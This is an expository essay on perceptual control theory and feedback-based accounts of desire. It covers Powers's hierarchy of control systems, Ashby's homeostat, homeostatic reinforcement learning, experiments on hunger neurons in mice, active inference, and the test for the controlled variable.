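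We could look at what happens next, since the bride will revise her expectation, but her wish has no effect on the weather. People also wish they had never been born, or that a committee would decide in their favour whatever they do. Defenders of the action-based theory can reply that these are wishes, not true desires. Anyone who says a desire is a reference value in a working loop will probably have to say the same.

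### Controlling what one perceives

Powers began developing his theory in 1953 with the physicist R. K. Clark, and the clinical psychologist R. L. McFarland soon joined them. In 1960 they published the theory, now known as perceptual control theory. Its central claim is that organisms, like other feedback systems, control what they perceive rather than what they do.

A driver on a windy day turns the steering wheel to keep the car in its lane. The view through the windscreen stays much the same, while the wheel's position changes with the wind and the slope of the road. A driver who held the wheel still would soon go off the road. Drivers have no preference about the wheel's position, and Powers noted that they can even work out the strength of a crosswind from how they are holding it. He therefore looked for purposes among the things a person senses, and he devised a test that disturbs those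 things to find which ones the person is controlling.

The claim that people control their perceptions makes it hard to say what they want. Cziko imagines Mary flying from San Francisco to New York to visit her sick son in hospital, and suggests that she is controlling her perception of herself as a good and loving mother. If that were all she wanted, a drug that made her see herself this way would do as well as the flight. But most mothers would refuse the drug, because they want their sons to have company and get better.

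A defender of the theory could say that Mary also wants not to be deceived, or that she is controlling her perception of her son rather than of herself. The second reply seems closer to the truth, but it makes the perception her way of keeping track of what she wants. A loop can correct only what it senses, but it doesn't follow that a person wants only the perception.

### From being a good host to the tension in a muscle

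The temperature set on a thermostat, its reference value, is the user's preference, as Yin (2013) argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*. Powers proposed that most of an animal's reference values come from other control systems inside the animal. These systems form a hierarchy, in which a higher system acts by sending a reference value to a lower one.

In the early stages of a fever, Cziko explains, the body's reference value for its own temperature rises, say from 37 °C to 39 °C. The patient is no colder than before but feels cold, shivers and reaches for a blanket. When the fever breaks, the reference value drops back to 37 °C, and the patient, still at 39 °C, feels too hot and throws the blanket off. In Powers's scheme, the error in the patient's temperature control produces a reference value for the system that fetches blankets. The felt lack is then the error at one level and the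 desire is the reference value at another, which may be why the error and the reference value both looked like plausible places for desire.

Higher systems couldn't control the muscles by adding their own commands to a lower system's action. As Yin explains, the added command would change what the lower system senses, and the lower system would cancel it by correcting the resulting error. In the room heater with a gain of 100, an extra command worth ten degrees of heat would raise the room's temperature by 10/101, or about a tenth of a degree, whereas raising the reference value by ten degrees would raise it by 9.9.

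Powers sorted perceptions into eleven levels, from the intensity of a single signal up to whole systems such as a self or a society. The table uses five of them to describe someone who wants to be a good host and whose guest has just sat down.

| Level | What the system senses | Reference value | How it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | how the host is treating the guest | hospitably | sets the goal of serving tea |
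| Sequence | how far the tea has got | boil, pour, carry, hand over | sets where the cup should be next |
| Relationship | where the cup is in relation to the guest | within the guest's reach | sets the position of the arm |
| Configuration | the position of the arm and hand | arm out, cup level | sets the strain in the tendons |
| Intensity | the strain in one tendon | a particular amount | contracts the muscle |

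If the cup is fuller than the host expected, the arm sinks a little. The system that controls the arm's position raises the reference values for strain, the muscles pull harder, and the host may not even notice. If the guest doesn't drink tea, the host can offer coffee, which changes much of the table but not the reference value in its top row. Powers estimated that the lowest level has 600 to 800 systems, each controlling the sensed strain in one tendon, and held that everything a person visibly does comes about through changes in these systems' reference values.

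Cziko observes that we explain why someone does something by going up the levels, and how they do it by going down. The host holds out an arm to bring the cup within reach, in order to serve the tea. So a particular desire, such as the desire to serve tea, is the output of another feedback system. Yin applies this to a painfully hot cup. A reflex normally pulls the hand away once the pain passes a certain limit. A reference value such as "do not drop this cup" can raise the limit, and that value may in turn come from "do not embarrass yourself".

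Philosophers also distinguish what people want as a means from what they want for its own sake, but their classification has another category that the hierarchy leaves out. A host wants to boil water as a means to making tea. Giving the guest tea, however, is a way of being hospitable, not a means to it, so the encyclopedia classes the desire to do it as a realizer desire. In the hierarchy, both desires are reference values that a higher system sends down.

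Several higher systems can send incompatible reference values to the same lower one. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) gives the example of a child who wants both to stay safe and to explore. Suppose one system has a reference value of two metres from the child's parent, another has a reference value of ten metres, and the two have the same gain. The child stops about six metres away, which matches neither reference value. With a gain of 10, the systems push in opposite directions with about 40 units of action each, and with a gain of 100, about 400. In a conflict, then, a higher gain does mean more striving, but nearly all of it is wasted because the two systems' actions cancel.

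### Testing the hierarchy

If the nervous system builds complicated perceptions out of simpler ones, people should take longer to control the complicated ones. Theories in which the brain issues commands to the muscles also predict that complex behaviour is slower, but attribute the delay to working out the commands. *Motor Control as the Control of Perception* (Marken, Mansell and Khatib, 2013) tries to separate the two explanations by using the same movement, a mouse click, for simple and complex tasks.

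Sixteen psychology students at the University of Manchester watched a shape jump between four positions arranged in a ring. The shape was a circle or a square, it moved clockwise or anticlockwise, and its size repeated in the order small, medium, large or the order small, large, medium. At random times the computer reversed one of these features, and a click changed it back. On each trial the student had to keep the shape a circle, keep it moving clockwise, or keep its size in the order small, medium, large. Every student did all three tasks at four speeds, with frames lasting 50, 100, 200 or 450 milliseconds. The score was the percentage of time the feature was in its target state. Marken and colleagues excluded two students who scored below the chance rate of 50 percent on several trials.

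At the fastest speed, the other fourteen participants controlled shape best, direction of movement next best, and order of sizes worst. Slowing the display from 50 to 100 milliseconds a frame improved their control of direction, but their control of order improved significantly only between 200 and 450 milliseconds. The effect of speed therefore depended on which feature they were controlling (F = 13.4, p < 0.001), as the theory predicted.

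Since the click was always the same, the differences must come mainly from how long the students took to perceive each feature. This supports the part of the theory about how perceptions build on one another, but it doesn't show that a higher system sends reference values to a lower one. Marken and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies of reaction times had already found that people identify complex stimuli more slowly than simple ones. Someone who believes in a hierarchy of commands can accept this too.

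Cziko describes a demonstration that bears more directly on this. One person holds an arm straight out and agrees to drop it as soon as someone pushes down on the hand. When the push comes, the arm resists for a fraction of a second, even though the push is in the direction the person means to move. A hierarchy would explain this, because the lower system opposes the push at once, while the higher system needs more time to change the lower one's reference value. But the same thing would happen if an ordinary reflex resisted the push until a command arrived from the brain.

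Powers also wrote a computer simulation of an arm that keeps its fingertip on a moving target. Three visual systems, one for each dimension of space, sense how far the finger is from the target and send reference values to three systems that control the joint angles. A seventh system keeps the arm facing the target. The simulated arm works without calculating in advance which angles or forces it will need. So a hierarchy like this can produce skilled movement, whether or not human arms work that way.

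### What sets the highest reference values?

The host serves tea to be hospitable, and may want to be hospitable in order to keep friends or be a decent person. If every reference value came from a higher control system, the series would never end, but a brain has a finite number of parts. Cziko grants that we eventually run out of higher goals and, when asked why, can only answer "because".

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already suggested where to look for the desire. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) defined an animal's essential variables as those closely related to its survival and to one another, so that a large change in one sooner or later brings large changes in the rest. Systolic blood pressure is an essential variable because a man soon dies if his drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one changes little else.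 On Ashby's definition, an animal survives as long as all its essential variables stay within certain limits.

Ashby wanted to explain how animals learn to stay within these limits when their genes don't specify in detail what to do. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may spit at it or walk almost into it, but it later learns to sit where it is neither too hot nor too cold. He proposed two feedback processes. In the first, the kitten and the fire continually affect each other. In the second, whenever an essential variable gets too close to its limits, something in the kitten changes how it reacts to the fire.

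Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to demonstrate the principle. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and each unit sends the others an electric current that depends on how far its magnet has turned. The currents turn the magnets, and the turning magnets change the currents. With some connections, the magnets settle in the middle and return there if someone pushes them. With others, they swing away faster and faster. Each unit also has a switch with 25 positions, which give its connections different strengths and directions. Ashby took these values from a published table of random numbers, and the four switches allow 390,625 combinations. When a magnet turns about 45° from the middle, its switch moves from one position to the next until the magnet comes back.

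In one trial with a single unit, the operator reversed a connection so that the magnet moved away from the middle. The switch passed through three positions that didn't help and stopped at the fourth, which did. In another trial, the operator joined two magnets with a glass fibre, which nobody had thought of when designing the machine. The machine became unstable, then reached new settings that worked with the fibre in place, and became unstable again when the operator removed it. Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. He compared it with an automatic pilot connected the wrong way round, which would keep rolling an aeroplane further over and never correct itself. A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but the growing roll would set its switches moving until they reached a setting that levelled the plane.

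Nothing in the homeostat represents the right settings. That makes the method very general but can make it slow. If each of twenty connections has an even chance of being right and the search stops only when all of them are, the search will take about a million tries on average. Ashby accepted that the principle was inadequate for large systems in which everything affects everything else, and spent several chapters on systems whose parts can adapt more or less separately.

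Powers used the idea to explain how a control hierarchy develops, crediting Ashby and the psychologist Donald Campbell. He called the process reorganisation. The body senses quantities such as its blood sugar, its temperature and the carbon dioxide in its blood, and compares them with what Powers called intrinsic reference values. He suggested, for lack of a better idea, that these values come from DNA. When a quantity differs from its reference value, the error causes random changes in the connections of the brain's control systems. The larger the error, the faster the changes come. When the error disappears, the changes stop and the brain keeps the connections it has at that point.

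The bacterium *E. coli* finds food in a similar way. It can't steer, so it swims in a straight line for a while and then tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a random direction. If the concentration of food is rising, it waits longer before it tumbles again. According to Powers, a bacterium that could steer would move towards the food only about 30 percent faster.

Reorganisation would let the cause of a desire differ from its object. A baby might come to want its mother nearby, rather than a change in its blood sugar, because her arrival has so often ended its hunger and cold. The same could be true of things people later come to want for their own sake. The encyclopedia mentions someone who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win, which is clearly not an innate desire. But this is a sketch. Powers admitted that he didn't know much about reorganisation and could speak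 only in generalities, and Di Paolo (2006) noted in a lecture on Ashby's principle that the mechanisms in real organisms remained to be specified.

Yin and Powers also put the essential variables in different places. Yin puts them at the top of the hierarchy, where all the other control systems ultimately serve them. Powers's account of reorganisation puts them to one side of it, because an error in them changes the connections between control systems and needn't set anyone's goals. If blood sugar is at the top, a hunger strike looks like a malfunction, but if it is to one side, the striker's highest reference value can be a political principle. Hunger would then make the striker's brain more likely to reorganise, perhaps in a way that ends the strike, but it wouldn't directly give the striker the goal of eating.

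On both views, the series of reference values ends inside the individual. No control system in the body set 37 °C as its normal temperature. We can still ask why it isn't 30 °C, and Cziko refers questions of that kind to evolution. Presumably, ancestors who kept to temperatures near 37 °C left more descendants. That explains where the reference value came from, but it doesn't add another goal above it. Ashby compared his principle to natural selection because both involve blind changes, only some of which last. But natural selection has no counterpart to the homeostat's relay, which closes when a magnet has turned too far. It doesn't measure how well a species is surviving and intervene when the numbers fall, and most species that have ever lived are extinct.

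## Do human desires behave like error correction?

If the desire for food is part of a feedback loop that corrects a shortage, it should grow with the shortage, fade as the person eats, and be absent when there is no shortage.

*The Mind in the Wheel* (SlimeMoldTimeMold, 2025), a series of 14 pseudonymous blog posts, treats feedback control as the basis of psychology and applies this account to nearly everything people feel. Its basic unit is the governor, a feedback system in the brain that acts through behaviour. The thirst governor senses how concentrated the blood plasma is and compares this with a reference value of about 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram. SlimeMoldTimeMold identifies the error as the signal that successful behaviour brings to zero. Drinking brings thirst to zero but leaves the blood at its normal concentration, so thirst must be the error.

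In this theory, an emotion is any conscious error signal that drives behaviour. Thirst, pain, shame and the need to urinate are all emotions. The body also regulates the copper in the blood, but this involves no emotion because it happens unconsciously and without any behaviour.

Happiness isn't an emotion in this sense, since people don't try to reduce it to zero. It arises when a governor corrects an error, and a large, quick correction produces more of it. Someone who reaches a warm lodge after a long winter hike gets rid of cold, hunger, thirst and tiredness almost at once. SlimeMoldTimeMold supposes, for illustration, that happiness halves every day. Someone who gained 50 points a day would then level off at 100, measured just after each gain, and someone who gained 10 would level off at 20. People who can satisfy every need immediately never build up a large error to correct, so they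 should end up with little happiness.

A person's governors all share one body, so they can conflict. The child in the last section, who wanted both to explore and to stay near a parent, stopped halfway because both control systems acted at once. SlimeMoldTimeMold proposes a selector, probably in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, that lets one action through and blocks its rivals. In the series' metaphor, governors vote for actions they predict will reduce their errors and against actions they predict will increase them. The number of votes depends on the size of the error, or perhaps of the predicted change. A gate ignores votes below a threshold, so a slightly cold person doesn't keep putting a jumper on and taking it off. The winning action also needs a clear margin. If drinking coffee gets 151 votes and running for the bus gets 152, the person stands still and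 misses the bus. SlimeMoldTimeMold also bases a theory of personality on differences in the strength of people's governors.

The selector and the gate explain why people mostly do one thing at a time and sometimes do nothing, which a diagram of a single loop doesn't show. SlimeMoldTimeMold admits that much of this is speculation. The theory has the most trouble explaining desires that have no governor of their own. For example, a student may want to learn Japanese, but people didn't evolve a governor for that. The series suggests that a weak executive function votes for studying, or that the governors for status and shame do when there is someone to impress. The first suggestion adds a source of desire that isn't error correction, and the second makes it hard to see how anyone could want to learn Japanese for its own sake.

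### Pleasure without a lack

Steven Byrnes, who writes about innate drives, agrees that feedback is important in the brain but doubts that it explains everything the brain does. The brain may need more than one theory, just as we don't expect a single theory to explain both the shoulder's ball-and-socket joint and how the kidney filters blood.

Anger doesn't behave like an error that people act to reduce. Byrnes observes that angry people tend to look for more reasons to be angry, and that anxious people dwell on everything that could go wrong. If anger makes people do things that increase it, the feedback is positive. For some anger, the real error may be a loss of status after an insult, and brooding may prepare the person to win it back. But SlimeMoldTimeMold identifies emotions as the signals that successful behaviour brings to zero, and in this case brooding increases the emotion.

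Pleasure often comes without any earlier lack. Relief after a long wait for a toilet fits the error-correction theory well, but people also enjoy a beautiful view, a joke or a first dose of heroin. Explaining the first of these by a shortage of views rules nothing out, because the enjoyment is the only evidence for the shortage. Byrnes treats pleasure as a brain signal that something good is happening, with the correction of an imbalance as one important case. This account covers the view and the heroin, but it predicts less because it doesn't specify which events set off the signal.

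The two accounts also disagree about whether a comfortable life makes depression more likely. SlimeMoldTimeMold expects people who never get very hungry, cold or lonely to be at risk of depression, since they have so few errors to correct. Byrnes would like to see statistics for this, because depression often begins after something goes badly wrong, such as the death of a loved one. Depression after a bereavement is compatible with the theory, since the death creates an error that nobody can correct, but it does suggest that comfort is not the usual cause.

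People also act on needs that they don't have yet. Byrnes sometimes avoids drinking water so that he won't need a toilet later, even though the error in his bladder governor is zero at the time. The series can partly explain this because its governors predict. The pain governor can vote against touching a hot stove before anything hurts. But to vote against the water, the bladder governor would need to take account of facts such as a long bus journey with no toilet. If every governor can draw on everything the person knows, that shared knowledge explains most of the behavior. In Byrnes's alternative, the brain forms plans, predicts their consequences and gives each plan a single value, which innate drives help to shape. He doesn't need a gate to explain why a slightly hungry person stays at home, since the person may simply value watching television more than going out for a meal.

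### Set points and settling points

Byrnes's most detailed example is a group of cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. Biologists call them AgRP neurons, after a protein they make, but they could fairly be called "hunger neurons". A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, and hormones from a full gut and from body fat inhibit them. They send signals to areas that affect hunger, pain tolerance and how much energy the animal uses to keep warm. This is clearly feedback, but it is hard to find a single reference value in it, or a part that subtracts a reading from that value.

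A quantity can stay steady without a reference value, as the water in the leaking bucket did. Suppose a man eats 2,400 kilocalories a day and burns 30 for every kilogram he weighs. His weight will settle at 80 kilograms. If tastier food raises his intake to 2,700, it will settle at 90. Biologists call this a settling point, in contrast to a set point, or reference value. If his body had a set point of 80 kilograms, he would get less hungry as his weight rose above it, and he would eat less.

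Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, argue that the set-point and settling-point descriptions are equivalent. For a system that settles at some value, we can write down a function that is lowest at that value and describe the system as minimizing it. But we can do the same for the bucket, so the equivalence doesn't show that anything in the body represents the value. Tastier food also moves a settling point but not a set point. The difference matters for desire because the reference value seemed the best candidate for what a person wants, and if the man's weight merely settles at 90 kilograms, no part of him is aiming at 90.

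### Hunger neurons at the sight of food

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) found that hunger neurons in live mice became less active when food appeared, mostly before the animals ate. For years, biologists had thought that this happened gradually, as nutrients and hormones from a meal reached the neurons. The researchers gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. They left ten mice without food overnight, then put a pellet of ordinary food in the cage. Five minutes later the signal had fallen by 37 percent. From videos of the mice, they estimated that 96 percent of the change had happened before the first bite.

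| Mouse | What the experimenters presented | Change in the signal | Time after presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasted | ordinary food | −37% | 5 minutes |
| Fasted | a rubber stopper | +5% | 5 minutes |
| Fed | ordinary food | −5% | 5 minutes |
| Fasted | peanut butter | −54% | 5 minutes |
| Fed | peanut butter | −24% | 5 minutes |
| Fasted | peanut butter it could see and smell but not eat | −39% | 2 minutes |
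| Fasted | peanut butter it could only smell | −12% | 1 minute |

The effect of smell alone wore off within eight minutes. When the experimenters took food away again, the signal recovered about ten times more slowly than it had fallen.

This is strange behaviour for an error signal, because a mouse is no better nourished just before its first bite than when the pellet arrives. Chen and colleagues suggest that the neurons anticipate the effect of the coming meal, and that the fall in their activity stops the mouse from searching for food once it has found some. Anticipation would be useful in a feedback loop with a long delay such as this one, because food takes time to digest and an animal that kept eating until the nutrients in its blood had recovered would eat too much.

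According to *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, the activity of neurons that excite the hunger neurons also drops within seconds of food appearing and then gradually recovers. But *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) distinguishes the hunger neurons' quick, brief response to the sight and smell of food from a slower, lasting response that depends on calories. So there is a loop that responds to nourishment, with a faster process on top of it.

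It was still unclear why a mouse eats if its hunger neurons have already become less active. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, used light to activate these neurons in well-fed mice with no food in the cage, then turned the light off before offering food. One minute of stimulation raised the amount the mice ate from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. After an hour of stimulation, mice pressed a lever for food 223 times, compared with 28 presses on a lever that did nothing. A half-hour wait between the stimulation and the food reduced their eating only modestly.

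Thirst worked differently. Mice licked a water spout 508 times while experimenters stimulated neurons that promote drinking, compared with 3 times without stimulation. But an hour of stimulation before the water arrived did not change how much they drank. In this respect thirst resembles the room heater, which acts only while there is an error. With hunger, the signal starts something that continues after the signal stops. If the hunger governor's votes depended only on the present error, it would lose most of them just as the mouse began to eat.

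### Reward as a shorter distance

Reinforcement learning, a theory that psychology shares with computer science, explains how an animal learns which actions bring the most reward. It doesn't usually explain why food is rewarding, or why a tenth doughnut is less rewarding than the first. Keramati and Gutkin fill this gap by defining reward in terms of the body's reference values. Let hᵢ be the current level of each regulated quantity and hᵢ* its reference value. The animal's drive, D, is its distance from the whole set of reference values:

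D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. If n and m are both 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose a woman lacks 3 units of food and 4 units of water. Her drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. A drink that supplies all the water she needs reduces her drive to 3, so its reward is 2. If she had lacked only water, the same drink would have reduced her drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4, so her hunger halves the drink's value. Needs therefore compete in this model without a separate mechanism to weigh them against each other, which fits evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that calcium shortage reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

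If drive is straight-line distance and there is only one need, a unit of water is worth 1 whether the woman lacks 4 units or 10, yet thirstier animals normally work harder for a drink. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this flaw by making n larger than m. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the deficit, so a unit of water is worth 7 to someone who lacks 4 units (16 − 9) and 19 to someone who lacks 10 (100 − 81). The model then also predicts risk aversion. To someone who lacks 10 units, a guaranteed 5 units are worth 75, while an even chance of 10 units or nothing is worth 50 on average.

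Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that seeks this kind of reward will also keep its body as close as possible to its reference values, provided that it cares less about later rewards than earlier ones. Return to straight-line distance and let the woman meet her two needs one after the other, with the second reward counting 0.9 times as much as the first. Drinking first gives 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, and eating first gives 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Drinking first is also better for her body, because it leaves a drive of 3 between the two steps instead of 4. For any route that ends at the reference values, if γ is the discount factor (0.9 here):

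total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

Maximizing the reward therefore minimizes the total drive. Without discounting, both orders would give a total reward of 5, and so would a dangerous route on which her drive rose to 50 before falling to zero. The proof shows that seeking reward could keep a body stable, but experiments would have to test whether animals' rewards have this form.

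The model accounts well for responses to needs that haven't arisen yet. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals received a signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up before there was any error. In the model, this is worthwhile because the value of an action includes its effects on drive over the next 24 hours. Someone who has suffered on long bus journeys could learn in the same way not to drink beforehand, but a first-time passenger would also need some ability to plan.

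Pleasures that don't fill a lack are harder for the model to explain. Animals like saccharin, for example, even though it has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates what a food will do for the body from its taste, and that saccharin's sweetness makes the estimate too high. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount of water sent straight to the stomach, even though both satisfied their thirst.

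Keramati and Gutkin add a constant, T, to the reward for very tasty food. T doesn't depend on any need, so they concede much of Byrnes's point about pleasure. They also show that, if drive is the square of the deficit and each portion supplies K units, adding T has the same effect as raising the reference value by T/2K. With T = 8 and K = 2, the animal eats as if its reference value were 2 units higher. So if an animal overeats chocolate, we can't tell from its eating alone whether it enjoys something it doesn't lack or has a higher reference value.

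### The lever and the salt

Another experiment tested whether a new bodily need can create a desire immediately. Rats repeatedly saw a metal lever enter the cage briefly, and each time they then got a taste as salty as the Dead Sea. They learned to find the lever itself repulsive. The experimenters then depleted the rats' bodies of sodium for the first time in their lives and presented the lever again. The first time the rats saw it in this state, they jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had always found such strong salt disgusting.

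The rats had no memory of pleasure that could have produced the desire, but the desire fits error correction. If the salt supplies 4 units of sodium, a rat with no deficit goes from a drive of 0 to a drive of 4, so the reward is −4. A rat that lacks 4 units goes from a drive of 4 to a drive of 0, so the reward is +4.

The formula isn't enough by itself, though. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning stores a value for each cue, and these rats had stored only negative values for the lever. They would have had to taste the salt again, this time while depleted, before the lever became attractive. An animal that remembers what the lever predicts and works out the value of salt from its current state could approach the lever at once. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their model that does this. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent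 Dopamine Responding* has since applied the theory to brain signals during salt appetite.

Incentive salience theory offers a different explanation. It separates liking from wanting, and holds that the body's state can change how much an animal wants something without any new learning. In Keramati and Gutkin's account of the theory, the bodily state multiplies a stored value. Multiplying −4 by a positive number can't make it positive, so explaining the salt experiment requires another rule, perhaps one that adds to the value. But the experiment supports the distinction between liking and wanting, since the rats wanted a lever that signalled something they had never liked.

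### Is hunger a desire?

Animals don't always adjust so quickly. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* contrasts cases in which animals take account of a change in their bodies with cases in which they don't. It gives the writer's children as an example of the latter. After missing a meal, they become grumpy rather than hungry, and when they take a bite, they are amazed at how much they wanted it.

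Rats can make the same mistake. In experiments on incentive learning, well-fed rats learn to press a lever for a food that is new to them. When the experimenters later make the rats hungry, the rats press no more than before unless they have already eaten that food while hungry. They seem to need to learn how good the food is when they are hungry.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin drew on this research in *Why Hunger Is Not a Desire* (2017). He takes desires to be states that give value to particular outcomes and so guide the choice of actions. Hunger influences behaviour less directly, by making food more rewarding to eat. The animal learns from this to value the food more when hungry. A hungry rat that hasn't learned this yet desires the food no more than it did when it was full.

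The rat has eaten the pellets and knows how to get them, which counts against the reply that it desires food and simply doesn't realize these pellets would satisfy its hunger. The salt experiment is a more serious difficulty, because the sodium-depleted rats wanted the lever before they had learned anything new. Butlin could answer that salt had always followed the lever whatever the rats did, so gnawing the lever wasn't a way of getting salt and might show attraction to a cue rather than a desire that guides a choice of action. If Butlin is right, the error signals in *The Mind in the Wheel* help cause desires but are not desires themselves. Homeostatic reinforcement learning can accommodate this, since it distinguishes the drive from the values an animal learns.

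### Goals that the body doesn't measure

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover social rewards or novelty, which have no obvious counterpart to blood sugar. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, extend it to goals that people acquire during their lives. A video game awards points, but an animal has to work out for itself how much an apple is worth. They propose that people learn reference values for things like financial security and professional status, and that an outcome has value when it brings them closer to these. A school student who wants to become a lawyer chooses that goal first, and then values studying for her exams because it brings her closer to law school. She doesn't need to compare every possible future.

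They support this with an experiment in which people managed a virtual zoo. On each turn, participants chose between offers of lions and elephants, and their pay depended on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. With two lions and six elephants, only another lion would increase their pay. Participants gave roughly equal weight to how many animals were on offer and to which kind they were short of. Activity in one part of the frontal cortex tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance, and activity in another tracked the imbalance itself. The behaviour is weak evidence for the theory, because balancing the zoo was also the way to earn the most money. The brain recordings are more interesting, because the signal that tracked the correction didn't depend on the total number of animals.

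Juechems and Summerfield accept that people also buy shoes on impulse and eat dessert when they are full. Money doesn't fit neatly either, because getting richer doesn't always reduce the desire for more. But some taxi drivers seem to have a daily target and go home once they reach it, even when customers are plentiful.

The theory explains how someone can pursue a goal that no part of the body measures, but it explains less well why she adopted that goal. It also needs a rule for goals that change. If the student gives up on law, her distance from the goal disappears. If every reduction in distance were rewarding, giving up an ambition would feel as good as achieving it, and it doesn't. The obvious remedy is to count only progress towards a goal the person still has, but we would then need another explanation of why people give up one goal for another.

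### Desires as predictions

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's approach, active inference, treats desires as a kind of prediction. Each kind of organism has states in which it is likely to be found, and the surprise of a state is −ln p, where p is the state's probability. An organism acts to keep its surprise low. On this view, an organism that wants water is roughly predicting that it won't be thirsty and acting to make that prediction come true.

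Keramati and Gutkin connect this to their theory by making the probability of a state proportional to e^(−D). When the woman's drink reduces her drive from 5 to 3, her surprise also falls by 2, and her new state is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as the old one. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also interprets learning and the choice of actions as ways of reducing surprise.

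Active inference is attractive partly because it brings curiosity into the same framework. Someone who isn't sure which tap is hot has a reason to test them, because the information will make later surprises less likely. SlimeMoldTimeMold has to add a special drive for curiosity, which votes for the actions with the least certain results.

But a prediction and a desire can conflict, as they did for the bride who expected rain. Byrnes mentions a prisoner who knows that a guard will beat him that afternoon. A defender of active inference can say that the prisoner also has a deeper prediction of being unhurt, which evidence doesn't change and which makes him protect himself. That may work, but the two predictions then differ in almost the same way that a belief ordinarily differs from a desire.

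Critics also ask why a creature that avoids surprise doesn't stay in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens. The usual answer is that human beings don't expect to live in such rooms, and that someone who stayed in one would grow hungrier and so enter increasingly surprising states. This is correct in Keramati and Gutkin's version, but only because they built the probabilities from the reference values. The philosopher Colin Klein argued in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018) that the dark room is a serious problem for theories that try to explain motivation purely by prediction. He thought Friston's general principle might avoid this problem, but only as a highly idealized model that isn't literally true of real animals.

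The two theories also differ on the mechanism. Active inference doesn't need a separate reward signal, whereas in Keramati and Gutkin's model an animal can learn to keep its body stable only by computing rewards. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that dopamine neurons, which respond to unexpected food and to hormones that signal hunger, probably carry this reward signal.

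## How can an observer find out what a system is controlling?

Chen and colleagues could record the activity of a mouse's hunger neurons, but an observer can usually study a system only from the outside. Watching how a feedback system acts can be a badly misleading way to find out what it is controlling, because a good feedback system acts mainly to cancel disturbances.

Powers had people use a handle to hold a bar of light steady against random disturbances. The correlation between the disturbance and the handle's position was normally above .99, while the correlation of either with the bar's position was normally below .1. Yet the bar was all that people could see, and the disturbance could affect them only by moving it. A psychologist looking for the cause of the handle movements would probably dismiss the bar because it hardly varied, and choose the disturbance, which nobody could sense.

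Richard Marken, an American psychologist who took up this kind of research after reading Powers, tested whether people were responding to the bar's movements after a delay, or in some complicated way that a simple correlation misses. He used the same disturbance twice in one session and described the results in a talk called *Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken, 2008). The handle movements in the two periods were almost the same, with a correlation of .97, but the correlation between the bar's movements was only .03. If particular movements of the bar were triggering particular movements of the hand, similar hand movements should have followed similar bar movements.

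An observer also learns less about the organism from the close relationship between disturbance and action than one might expect. Suppose a rat works to keep its food supply at two pellets a minute. If each pellet requires 10 presses of a lever, the rat will press 20 times a minute, and if each requires 20 presses, it will press 40 times. The rat wants the same amount of food in both cases, and the lever's setting determines how much pressing that takes, so the faster pressing doesn't show that smaller rewards make the rat keener. If the experimenter also supplies one free pellet a minute, the two rates should fall to 10 and 20, and with two free pellets the rat should stop. Powers reports that real animals do press faster when each pellet requires more presses, and stop when they get enough free food, though he expected the rule to fail when the number required was extreme.

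### The test for the controlled variable

William James, one of the founders of American psychology, contrasted Romeo with iron filings in 1890. The filings move towards a magnet as directly as Romeo moves towards Juliet. But if a card is in the way, the filings stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo climbs over or goes round a wall between him and Juliet. *The Study of Living Control Systems* (Marken, 2021) gives the example of a mother who offers her crying baby food, a clean nappy and a cuddle in turn, to find out what the baby is crying for.

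Powers turned this kind of guesswork into a procedure, which he and Marken call the test for the controlled variable. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling, and define it precisely enough to measure.
2. Work out what a certain disturbance would do to the variable if the system were not controlling it.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure the variable.
4. If the variable changes about as much as predicted, reject the guess and make another.
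5. If it changes much less, check that the system can sense the variable, and that the system's own actions are cancelling the disturbance.
6. Try other disturbances, and revise the guess until the variable resists all the ones that ought to affect it.

The second step keeps an observer from mistaking ordinary stability for control. A heavy wardrobe doesn't move when someone leans on it, but the observer could predict that from its weight and the friction of the floor, so its steadiness is no evidence of control. The fifth step keeps the observer from attributing control to the wrong system. A guard sitting in an office overnight can feel that the temperature stays at 20 °C despite the cold outside, but if the thermostat alone keeps it there, the guard isn't controlling it.

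Powers demonstrated the procedure with four bars side by side on a screen, each with its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four by the same amount, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. He asked people to choose one bar and hold it steady. The chosen bar stayed where it was while the other three wandered. People lost control of the chosen bar when he covered it with a strip of cardboard, but not when he covered the others.

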